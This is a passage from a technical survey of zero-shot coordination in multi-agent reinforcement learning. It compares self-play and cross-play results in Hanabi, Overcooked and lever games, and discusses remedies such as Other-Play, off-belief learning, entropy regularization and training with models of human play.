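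The theory covers some populations whose agents learn differently. *conventions revisited* shows that a population can mix agents with different choice rules in any combination and keep the same stochastically stable convention, provided that each rule satisfies a certain asymmetry condition. But those agents, like the agents in every other model above, learn together, so a player who changes course gives the others a reason to respond. Two agents whose developers trained them independently and then froze them share no such process, so the outcome when they meet combines the results of two separate histories.

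In the running stag hunt, suppose that each developer's training run ends at stag with probability 1/4 and at hare otherwise, as the replicator equation predicts for evenly spread starting points. In self-play the agents average 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25. When two agents from different runs are paired, both hunt stag with probability 1/16 and both hunt hare with probability 9/16. In the remaining 6/16 of pairings, one gets 3 and the other gets 0. The cross-play average is therefore 2.5, which is 0.75 below the self-play average. If the developers instead used a learning rule that always ends at hare, self-play and cross-play would both average 3. This rule looks worse to a developer who tests agents only with their training partners, but it does better in cross-play because every run ends at the same equilibrium. A rule that always ended at stag would score 4 in both tests, but only if all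 the developers adopted it, since a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter gets 0.

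## Repeated training runs in cooperative games

The stag hunt calculation assumed that we know how often training ends at each equilibrium. In larger games nobody can work that out in advance, so researchers measure the result by training the same method with several seeds and testing the agents in cross-play. In most of the games below, the players share a single score, but later studies used this design for the board game Diplomacy and for pricing algorithms, where the players' interests conflict.

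### Joint policy correlation

An early version comes from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved around small grid worlds and saw only the squares near them, mostly those in front. The researchers repeated each experiment with different seeds and put the scores in a joint policy correlation matrix, which has the same layout as the cross-play matrix. They summarised it as an average proportional loss,

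R = (D − O)/D,

where D is the mean self-play score and O is the mean cross-play score. This is the self-play–cross-play gap as a share of the self-play score.

In a laser tag game, an agent earns a point by hitting the other agent twice with a light beam. On the smallest map, two agents from the same run together earned 30.44 points per episode, while two agents from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34 percent. On the largest map, where the agents saw a smaller part of the world, the totals were 20.15 and 5.71, a loss of 72 percent. In two other games on similar grids, the loss was only 0.3 percent when the agents collected apples and 2.2 percent when both had to reach a destination, presumably because neither task needed much coordination.

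Lanctot and colleagues describe the loss as overfitting to the other agent's policy. This is safer than attributing it to conflicting conventions, because laser tag players are opponents as much as partners, and an agent may have learned where its training opponent tends to go. A better test of conventions would use a game in which the players share every point and depend on each other's signals.

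### Hanabi

The card game Hanabi became the standard test after *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark. The 50 cards come in five colours and five ranks. Players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score one point per card placed, up to 25. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and each discard restores one. The players lose a life when either of them plays a card that doesn't fit any stack, and the game ends when they lose their third life.

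Bard and colleagues calculate that players can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to fully identify all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a partner points to a single red card, the player holding it may infer that it is playable, since the partner had little other reason to mention it. A pair can also use an arbitrary code, such as "blue" for "play your oldest card". Many codes would work equally well if both players followed them, so Hanabi has the same selection problem as the ten levers.

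Bard and colleagues did 50 two-player training runs with a reinforcement learning method called ACHA. About a third of the runs got stuck below 15 points. For cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs, the researchers used the ten best runs. These agents mostly failed together, and *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) puts their scores between 0 and 5. Poor training cannot explain the failure, since all ten runs scored at least 20 in self-play. The scores do make the failure look more complete than it was, because a pair that placed 12 cards and then lost its last life got 0, not 12.

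Agents from different training runs learned to use the same hints differently. One agent gave colour hints to show that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used the choice of colour to show which card its partner could play.

Runs of a second method, Rainbow, instead learned nearly identical strategies, in which a rank hint usually meant that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons. Rainbow agents remembered only the last action, which ruled out most complicated codes. They also explored so much at first that almost every game scored zero, which may have pulled every run's estimates of its actions' values towards zero. The runs would then have effectively started learning from the same point, and so in the same basin of attraction. But the best Rainbow agent scored badly when paired with the ACHA agents, so agreement among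 runs of one method does not carry over to partners trained by another.

### Twelve agents per method

Hu and colleagues ran a larger comparison as a baseline for Other-Play, their training method. They trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi, using three seeds for each of four network designs. They trained another 12 with an auxiliary task of predicting whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown. Every pairing played 10,000 games.

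| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |

The auxiliary task raised the self-play score by 0.12 points and the cross-play score by 15.13. A developer who tested only in self-play would have seen almost no difference between the two methods. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on the literal information in the hints, which is the same for every partner.

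The last column shows how much one run can affect the mean cross-play score. Twelve agents give 132 cross-play pairings, counting each order of play separately, and each agent appears in 22 of them. Removing the worst agent raises the mean from 17.65 to 21.09, so that agent must have averaged about 0.45 points in its 22 pairings. It could work with none of the other eleven agents, which were broadly compatible with each other, but it must have scored about 24 in self-play because self-play scores varied so little between runs.

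To see what the agents had learned, Hu and colleagues had some of them play 1,000 self-play games each and counted how often each action followed each hint. One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to get its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand. Another SAD agent responded to that hint by playing its second card. If these two were paired and the first gave this hint to get a useless card discarded, the second would play a different card instead. If that card didn't fit, they would lose a life, and three such mistakes end the game. Either response would have been correct with the agent's own training partner.

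### Incompatible conventions or brittleness

This example looks like a conflict of conventions, but other failures that contributed to the average of 2.52 may have had different causes. Some agents may have been brittle, like the Bobs in the Button Game, and played badly in situations that their training partners never produced.

Only incompatible conventions are evidence of equilibrium selection. Practice in more varied situations can cure brittleness, but it doesn't teach an agent which convention an unfamiliar partner will follow.

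Gessler and colleagues used this difference to find out why agents fail with strangers in the cooking game Overcooked. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play episodes that began from states collected while agents from different runs played together. The second group therefore saw many of the situations that strangers produce without training with strangers. The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores.

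| Kitchen layout | Ordinary training | Training from varied states |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination (original) | 199, 138 | 200, 193 |
| Coordination Ring (original) | 214, 96 | 269, 198 |
| Counter Circuit (original) | 163, 59 | 184, 140 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple (new) | 154, −55 | 156, −17 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple (new) | 145, −81 | 161, −55 |
| Demo Cook Simple (new) | 172, 36 | 170, 112 |

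Much of the gap closed in the three original layouts, and almost all of it closed in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in the original game came mainly from brittleness, and that the game is a poor test of coordination.

In the new layouts, one cook knows the recipe and the other has to find it out. Ordinary self-play agents solved this with private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with a stranger, some agents stood still and others kept delivering the wrong dish, which brought penalties. Training on varied states helped only a little in the first two new layouts, as one would expect if the signals conflicted. It helped much more in Demo Cook Simple, where the ingredients that one cook puts in the pot reveal the recipe.

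However, all ten runs shared the same pool of states, so they were no longer fully independent. Practising from the same states may also have made their habits more alike. The improvement is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much of the gap was due to brittleness than to an exact measure.

### Three ways to tell them apart

The most obvious check is to compare the agents' conventions directly by counting how each agent responds to hints in self-play. Self-play keeps each agent in familiar situations, so a difference in the counts does not come from failing to adapt to an unfamiliar partner. But the counts average over many situations, so they may differ between two agents that share a convention but give hints at different stages of the game.

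Comparing two agents' choices after the same sequence of moves is more precise. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* for 30 Hanabi agents, ten from each of three methods, in all 900 pairings. They measured how often an agent's new partner took the same action its training partner would have taken. Pairs with more matching actions scored higher, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. Both explanations predict this result, though, because a partner that acts differently may be following another convention and also puts the agent in unfamiliar situations.

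Another check is whether the agents fall into compatible groups. If training ends at one of a few conventions, agents that share a convention should do well together and badly with the rest. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) measures how compatible agents i and j are with

s(i, j) = [J(i, j) + J(j, i)] / [J(i, i) + J(j, j)],

where J(i, j) is again an entry in the cross-play matrix. In the earlier matrix for the levers, runs A and C have a similarity of (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1, and runs A and B have a similarity of 0. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, sort agents by clustering similar rows of the cross-play matrix. Their alternative is to look for a small set of conventions that would reproduce the matrix, with each agent belonging to each convention to some degree. The runs in *ConventionPlay* did form distinct clusters.

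Brittle agents can form clusters too. In the Button Game, two runs that happened to settle on the same button would succeed together and might fail with all the others, even though the players don't need to agree on a button. The method that reconstructs the matrix cannot detect this, because it assumes that any two agents with the same convention are compatible. It also requires the researcher to set the number of conventions.

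Scripted partners can help show whether an agent fails with a new partner because their conventions differ or because the agent is brittle, provided the programmers vary one thing at a time. Suppose one competent script uses a certain hint to mean "discard your first card", and another uses it to mean "play your second". An agent that has learned the first meaning should do well with the first script and badly with the second. If it fails even with the first script because the script's timing or other moves are unfamiliar, it is brittle.

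The attempts in Hanabi were much cruder than this. Bard and colleagues paired ACHA agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program. SmartBot crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's code assumed no player would make, and after simple repairs the pairs scored zero. *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023) reports that Rainbow agents also failed with scripted partners that used other strategies. Those partners differed from the training partners in both their conventions and the situations they produced, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

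### Finding the convention within the game

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) similarly criticize cross-play scores. They write that a drop in score shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where the players used it. The Button Game suggests that a drop may not even show that a convention existed. Fukushima and Puphal instead look for plays that succeed more often than the literal meaning of the hints can explain.

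They use a measure from Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*. Before each play, a program calculates the probability that the card will fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. Suppose the hints show that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. If eight unseen cards match the hints and three of them would fit, the card fails with probability 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If players in such positions actually fail 10 percent of the time, the gap is 52.5 percentage points.

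Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero in the long run if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. A nonzero gap therefore shows that the choices conveyed something more. That extra information need not come from a convention, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards also produces a positive gap. A convention can also exist when the gap is zero, because an agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe always has a gap of zero. The gap was 26.2 points for pairs of human players and −0.6 for pairs of rule-based programs.

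Fukushima and Puphal break the gap down by situation. They studied five levels of agents. The first level learned to take past actions literally, and each later level could infer more from them. At the fifth level, about three quarters of the total gap came from cards played immediately after a colour hint pointed to them. Based on the literal content of the hints, 41.1 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8 percent did. The agents had evidently learned that a colour hint marks a card as playable. Human players also relied on a rule that these agents hardly used, in which a hint about one card means that the partner should play another. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about a different card, the predicted failure rate was 69.6 percent and the actual rate was 5.7 percent.

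Fukushima and Puphal then blocked the plays that seemed to depend on a convention and measured how many points the agents lost. Blocking any common play also puts the agents in unfamiliar positions, where they may play worse, so as a control they blocked plays at random at the same rate. Blocking plays in the situation that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, but random blocking lowered it by 0.27. The 0.12-point difference attributable to the convention itself could be due to chance. Blocking plays in the top eight situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, whereas the eight separate effects added up to only 0.77, apparently because the agents had substitutes for the blocked plays. For example, when the researchers blocked plays immediately after a colour hint, the agents often made them a turn later.

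Fukushima and Puphal applied the method to human games and to this one family of agents, but not to runs as incompatible as those of the SAD agents. The size of the gap alone would not distinguish such runs, because two agents with opposite codes can beat the literal odds by the same amount. A fuller test would find the situations with the largest gaps in each agent's self-play and compare the agents' responses in them. It would then check whether the pair loses its lives in those situations or in positions that neither agent met in training.

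### What repeated runs leave out

Most of these experiments vary little besides the seed, but separate developers would also choose different networks and training methods, and those choices can matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues trained ten SAD agents that differed only in their seeds. The agents averaged 14.12 points in cross-play, far above the 2.52 that Hu and colleagues reported for agents with different network designs. The two studies may also have differed in other training settings, so network design may not explain the whole gap. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, achieved nearly perfect cross-play between seeds in Hanabi with ordinary self-play, mainly by rewarding the agents more for keeping their actions random during training, so the SAD result does not hold for self-play in general.

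Details of the code can also matter very little. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 agents with 22 implementations of Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game, and kept the 11 implementations whose agents played well enough. When paired, agents from different runs of the same implementation averaged 4.89 points, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. This suggests that tests that change only the seed may miss little, but the result covers one game and one method, and all the implementations followed the same basic recipe.

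In some tasks, agents from separate training runs work well together. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents trained from five seeds and found that they did about as well in cross-play as in self-play. Driving on a street map with marked lanes may involve fewer arbitrary choices than giving hints in Hanabi.

Repeated runs also rarely show why some reach different conventions. The seed sets the initial weights, the shuffles and the exploratory moves together, and researchers usually compare the agents only after training. To find when a convention became fixed, they could save copies of a run at regular intervals and continue each copy several times with new random choices. If every continuation from the untrained network reached the same convention, the initial weights would have determined it. If the continuations agreed only from some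 later copy onwards, something before that point in training would have determined the convention, and researchers could change individual early games to find out what. The same test could check Bard and colleagues' suggestion that Rainbow's runs agree because early failures give them a common starting point.

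## Experiments that change the learning rule

Methods for zero-shot coordination can help test why separately trained agents fail to coordinate with each other. If they fail because each training run settles on its own arbitrary code, then a learning rule under which such codes earn no reward should fix the problem. Researchers can test this by keeping the game the same, changing the learning rule, and measuring how much cross-play improves.

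### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, targets codes that depend on a game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. For example, swapping two levers that both give a reward of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping a lever that gives 1 with one that gives 0.9 is not, because it changes the rewards.

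In self-play, training looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest average score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. An agent trained this way cannot rely on its partner to choose the same one of several equivalent options.

In the lever game with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, two players who always pull lever 3 score 1 in self-play. Other-Play randomly relabels the partner's levers, so the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine equal levers and the expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11. No symmetry moves the odd lever, so two players who pull it score 0.9 under every relabelling. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise pulls one of the nine, the Other-Play score is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest at q = 1. In the experiment,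 Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs. Training for the best self-play score would never select the odd lever, since the pair would score more by both pulling any one of the others.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, which gives 120 symmetries. Other-Play randomly relabels the colours for each player separately in every training game. If one player hints blue to mean "play your oldest card", the partner may see a green or red hint, so the pair cannot learn the code. The hint still correctly identifies cards that share a colour. Hu and colleagues added this procedure to both versions of SAD, their baseline method.

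| Base method | Self-play, without and with Other-Play | Cross-play, without and with Other-Play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97, 23.93 | 2.52, 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09, 24.06 | 17.65, 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores, and it closed about 60 percent of the gap between self-play and cross-play for plain SAD and about 69 percent for SAD with the auxiliary task. Codes that gave each colour its own meaning disappeared. One Other-Play agent mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card or to narrow down a later rank hint. Another used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that shuffling the colours does not disrupt because it treats them all alike. Agents with the simplest network had almost perfect cross-play, while larger networks learned more varied strategies.

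This is good evidence that colour codes caused some of the failures. But an agent whose partner's colours keep changing gets more varied practice, which could also make it less brittle.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent from earlier work. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, keeping the points they had already scored if they lost their last life. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seeds, so its compatibility with other runs of the same method did not extend to people. The two agents were trained in different set-ups, so Other-Play may not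 account for the whole difference.

### Treating past moves as random

A code needs a receiver who reads more into a move than its literal content. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, proposed a method that controls how much an agent can read into its partner's moves. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a starting policy, π₀, which usually picks legal moves at random.
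2. They train a belief model to estimate what a player cannot see, which in Hanabi is the player's own hand. The model assumes that everybody has followed π₀ so far. A random player is no more likely to hint at a card because it is playable, so the model learns only the literal content of hints.
3. At each turn in training, the program draws a possible hand from the belief model. It simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply as if that hand were real, with the partner following the current version of the new policy, π₁.
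4. The agent updates its estimate of the move's value from this imagined game instead of the real one. Training continues until π₁ settles down.

The agent therefore interprets past moves as random but expects sensible play from then on. Hu and colleagues proved that in a turn-based game with a fixed maximum length, π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in choosing moves determine π₁ completely. The last player's beliefs depend only on π₀, and those beliefs determine the value of each of its moves. Those values determine what the player before it should do, and so on back to the first move. In theory, every seed should therefore end at the same policy.

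A small game illustrates the method. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light or leave it off, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stop for 0.5. Self-play agents learned to use the light as a code and scored 10 with their own partners. When agents from different runs played together, about half the pairs scored −10.

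Under off-belief learning, Bob ignores the light, because a random Alice would turn it on equally often for either animal. Guessing would then earn him 0 on average, so he would end the game for 0.5 points instead. Alice does better by giving up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, because he can then guess correctly and earn 10. The pair scores 5, and so do pairs of agents from different runs. An Alice trained only to do well with a random Bob would end the game for 1 point, because a random Bob would ignore the animal even if he saw it.

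In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play without using conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 percent of the cards they played. Hu and colleagues then used this policy as π₀ to train a second level, and repeated the process up to a fourth. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner chose a hint for the reasons a level-1 agent would have, so it can infer that the hinted card is useful. This reintroduces conventions, but in principle every run derives the same ones. Level-4 agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, compared with 21.77 in cross-play for Other-Play on the same network. In the cat-and-dog game, however, higher levels began to differ between runs because small training errors grew from level to level.

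K-level reasoning, a related method, also starts from a random player. Each level learns the best reply to the level below it. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training five levels. When the levels were trained one at a time, the fifth-level agents averaged 22.77 points with the fourth-level agents they had trained with, but 17.04 with fourth-level agents from other runs. When all levels were trained at once, so that each agent's partner kept changing, the scores were 23.47 and 23.16. The average cross-play score between fifth-level agents rose from 17.17 to 22.14.

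Brittleness seems to explain part of the failure. With one-at-a-time training, pairs from different runs lost all their lives in about 20 percent of games, compared with 0.4 percent for pairs trained together. In more than 90 percent of the losses that Cui and colleagues checked, the agent estimated that its last, fatal play would gain points and that safe moves would lose them. They take this as a sign that the agent was in positions it had not learned to evaluate. But a misread hint could also make an agent overestimate a play, so conflicting codes may have contributed.

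### Learning the symmetries

Other-Play only works if somebody supplies the game's symmetries. This is easy for card colours, but finding every symmetry in a large game can be infeasible. *Expected Return Symmetries* proposes learning symmetries from trained agents. It also defines them more broadly than Other-Play does, counting any relabelling that turns the best self-play policies into other equally good ones, even if it changes the path the game takes.

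For Hanabi, five simulated developers each independently trained six self-play policies and searched for relabellings under which these policies still scored well. Each developer then used its best 11 relabellings for Other-Play.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

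With this base method, the colour symmetries closed only about a quarter of the gap, much less than they did for SAD, while the learned relabellings closed about 90 percent. Colour codes alone therefore cannot explain most of the failures. The learned relabellings are a wider set, and they make an agent practise with partners whose strategies differ in other ways too.

The result in the newer version of Overcooked is less impressive. On one kitchen layout, average cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8 while self-play fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two shrank by more than 90 percent, but mainly because the agents became much worse with their own partners. A repair should therefore raise cross-play, not just reduce the gap.

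### Rewarding randomness

Ordinary self-play can also produce compatible agents if their actions stay random enough during training. Many reinforcement learning methods add a reward for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions.

Two equal levers show how this affects equilibrium selection. If each player pulls lever A with probability x, lever A pays 2x − 1 more on average than lever B. With a weight of α on entropy, learning can settle only where

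x = 1/(1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/α)).

At α = 0.25, a small lead for either lever grows until both players choose it about 98 percent of the time. When α is above 0.5, the only solution is x = 0.5, and any lead shrinks to zero. There is then one basin of attraction instead of two, so the starting point no longer affects the outcome.

Forkel and colleagues proved a general version for cooperative games. Above some finite entropy weight, learning from any starting policy leads to the same policy, and that policy respects every symmetry of the game. The proof covers policies stored as complete tables that follow the exact gradient in continuous time. In an earlier version of the paper, they also claimed to prove the result for training in discrete steps with noisy estimates, as in practice, but they found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present that result as a conjecture.

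In two-player Hanabi, raising the entropy weight from 0.01 to 0.05 nearly closed the gap between cross-play and self-play. Cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. In three-player games, cross-play scores rose from 3.57 to 24.28. After training, each agent always took its most probable action, which removed the leftover randomness.

Too much randomness can also rule out good strategies. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, Bob gets 1 point for stopping. If showing him the animal deducts 3 points and he always guesses, Alice gains from showing it only if he is right more than 70 percent of the time. Agents trained at high entropy found this solution. With an 8-point deduction, he has to be right more than 95 percent of the time, which is too reliable for a Bob who must stay random during training. The agents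 broke the symmetry at low entropy, and at high entropy Alice ended the game for 1 point, although showing Bob the animal could have earned the pair 2. In the card game Yokai, the gap closed only at entropy levels where the agents could no longer learn to play well.

High-entropy training also fails in the lever game with the 0.9 lever. Agents that spread their choices almost evenly learn that each of the nine levers that pay 1 is slightly better than the one that pays 0.9, because its expected payoff is 1 × 0.1 rather than 0.9 × 0.1. They end up choosing among the nine and score about 0.11.

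Off-belief learning gives the same score. It cannot select an equilibrium when players move simultaneously, so researchers have to make the players move in turn and hide the first move from the second player. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so it also prefers the nine levers. The first player anticipates this and does the same. Both methods lead every run to the same policy, but in this game that policy is to guess among the nine levers.

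### What the repairs show about the cause

How well Hanabi agents do in cross-play depends heavily on the learning rule, even when they do equally well in self-play. Adding Other-Play to SAD removed arbitrary colour codes and greatly improved cross-play, so such codes clearly caused some of the cross-play failures.

The remaining improvement is harder to divide between removing codes and reducing brittleness, because high entropy, changing partners and random relabelling all put agents in more varied situations as well as making codes harder to establish. Training a control group of Hanabi agents from varied states without removing the codes, as Gessler and colleagues did in Overcooked, could help separate the two effects. If Other-Play agents still did much better in cross-play than this group, variety alone would not explain the improvement.

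### When several solutions remain

Treutlein and colleagues found a deeper problem with Other-Play. Their two-stage lever game has two levers and two rounds. The players get 1 for matching and −1 for not matching, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. The levers are interchangeable, so the best the players can do at first is choose at random. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

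Both plans have an expected score of 0.5, and both are optimal under Other-Play. No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so Other-Play never makes an agent that repeats practise with one that switches. If two such agents meet, they fail in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and their expected score is −0.5. Learned relabellings do not solve this game either.

Treutlein and colleagues defined a game between developers to analyse the problem. Each developer gets the same cooperative game, but with the labels scrambled separately, and applies a learning algorithm to it. One agent from each developer then takes part in cross-play. They proved that Other-Play can be suboptimal in this setting, and suggest that this may explain the gap of more than 8 points that plain Other-Play left in Hanabi.

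They also proved that adding a shared tie-breaking rule solves the problem as they had defined it. In their experiments, each developer trained up to 32 candidate policies. A fixed, randomly generated function assigned each candidate a number, and the developer kept the one with the highest number. This worked well, but only because all the developers had agreed in advance to use the same arbitrary function, and zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid such conventions.

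Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter setting in which developers may share high-level ideas but not code, seeds or parameters. A general preference for simple strategies might then justify choosing "repeat" over "switch". They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they give no formal definition.

### Different descriptions of the same game

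Developers who share a learning rule may still apply it to different games. Training in simulation normally assumes that all developers have identical simulators. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) object in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that this would rarely be true of separate developers of disaster-response robots, for example.

Suppose two levers are worth 5.2 and 5.0, and two agents score only if they pull the same one. Each agent's developer estimates both values with independent errors of standard deviation 1, and the agent pulls the lever that looks better. Each agent picks the better lever about 56 percent of the time. Although both follow the same sensible rule, they match only about 51 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected if they chose at random.

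Anwar and colleagues' solution is to make agents reason about the true game, which is hidden from them. They train agents on many versions of a game, and each agent sees its own inaccurate description of the version it is playing. One test was a 16-round lever game in which the players could see each other's previous choices. Agents trained for one fixed level of error coordinated well with partners at the same level. But if one agent had better information than its partner, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse information.

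Agents that trained with many error levels did better. Even when one agent's description was very inaccurate, the pair could use the other agent's accurate knowledge and did about as well as two well-informed agents. They also coped with some uncertainty about how accurate the partner's description was. But training only one of the two agents this way helped little. Developers still have to agree on the range of possible games and roughly how their descriptions might be wrong, though this is less demanding than sharing a simulator.

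### Different code

Developers who agree on both the learning rule and the game would still write their own code. This made almost no difference to Other-Play in the Yokai test by Wolski and colleagues, where the implementations differed in details such as network type, initial weights, number of layers and learning rate schedule. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average score was 4.61 to 5.17 points within an implementation and 4.75 to 4.94 across implementations, so any effect of the code beyond that of the seed was too small to detect.

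However, one research team wrote all the variants, so the study did not test how separate teams would interpret a written description of the method. Other set-ups are more sensitive to implementation choices. In Hanabi, larger networks made Other-Play less effective, and Forkel and colleagues found that networks without memory needed a much higher entropy weight to become compatible.

### Agreeing on the rule

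In all these tests, both agents are trained with the same general method. Results are less encouraging when agents trained with different methods play Hanabi together. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that mostly uses rank hints to tell its partner to play a card. Color Bot uses colour hints instead, because the researchers gave it an extra reward for colour hints early in training. Clone Bot imitates human games.

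| Method | Cross-play within the method | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |
| K-level reasoning with an added best response | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 | 16.59 |

The final row shows an agent that Cui and colleagues trained to play well with all levels of the hierarchy. Agents from each method scored at least 21 points in cross-play with other agents trained the same way, but no method's agents scored that high with all three outside partners. Color Bot is also an example of path dependence, since a temporary reward early in training led to a lasting convention that Other-Play agents could not work with.

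Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play by asking which learning rule makers of self-driving cars should agree on if their cars must interact. They argued that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, although Treutlein and colleagues showed that this argument assumes a single best solution. The lever game with the odd lever meets that assumption, but even there, a designer who expects a rival to use self-play has no reason to switch from self-play to Other-Play. Two Other-Play agents score 0.9, and two self-play agents from separate runs average 0.11. An Other-Play agent paired with a self-play agent always scores 0, because the self-play agent never pulls the odd lever.

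The choice of learning rule is therefore a coordination game with more than one equilibrium. The choice is easy in this example because Other-Play is better for any designer who thinks the rival is more than about 11 percent likely to use it. Hanabi has several good rules, and none is best with every partner. Rival developers would have to agree on a training method, or perhaps on shared written principles for language models, and they may not want to reveal how they train their systems. Without such an agreement, a cross-play score between agents trained by the same method is weak evidence of how those agents will do with a competitor's.

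## Experiments that change the training partners

A developer can choose its own agent's training partners even if it cannot get its rivals to adopt the same learning rule. Researchers have varied the partners while keeping the learning method roughly fixed, to see whether partners determine which convention an agent learns. These experiments also test whether training agents with as many different partners as possible helps them work with strangers, as is often proposed.

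### Training with a model of people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version of Overcooked that many later studies use. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for 20 points. All the agents learned with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but some trained in self-play, some in a population that learned together, and some with a model of human play.

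To build the human model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to predict a player's next move. They made two models from separate halves of the recordings, one for training agents and one to stand in for a person in the tests. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the test model they struggled to score even as well as an agent that simply imitated human play. Agents trained with the human model did much better. In a study with 60 people, those agents scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two.

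In a ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks block each other unless they walk around it in the same direction. Self-play agents usually expected one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Agents trained with the human model tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when they carried onions. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

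A preferred walking direction is a convention, but ignoring a pot looks more like brittleness. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the human model, which moves more randomly than a self-play agent, may have helped only by putting its partner in more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained in a population, which should have been more robust, failed in the same way. The population is a weak control, since agents that learn together in a game with shared rewards tend to become alike. Gessler and colleagues later closed much of the gap between self-play and cross-play in three of these kitchens just by varying the starting states, although they tested with other agents, not people. Carroll and colleagues' results therefore show that training partners matter, but they don't show that the agents learned a human convention.

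### Partners at several skill levels

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to do without recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their seeds.
2. Keep three frozen copies of each agent: one untrained, one from when it earned half its final reward, and one fully trained.
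3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies.

The seeds are meant to supply different conventions, and the earlier copies supply different levels of skill. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five kitchens.

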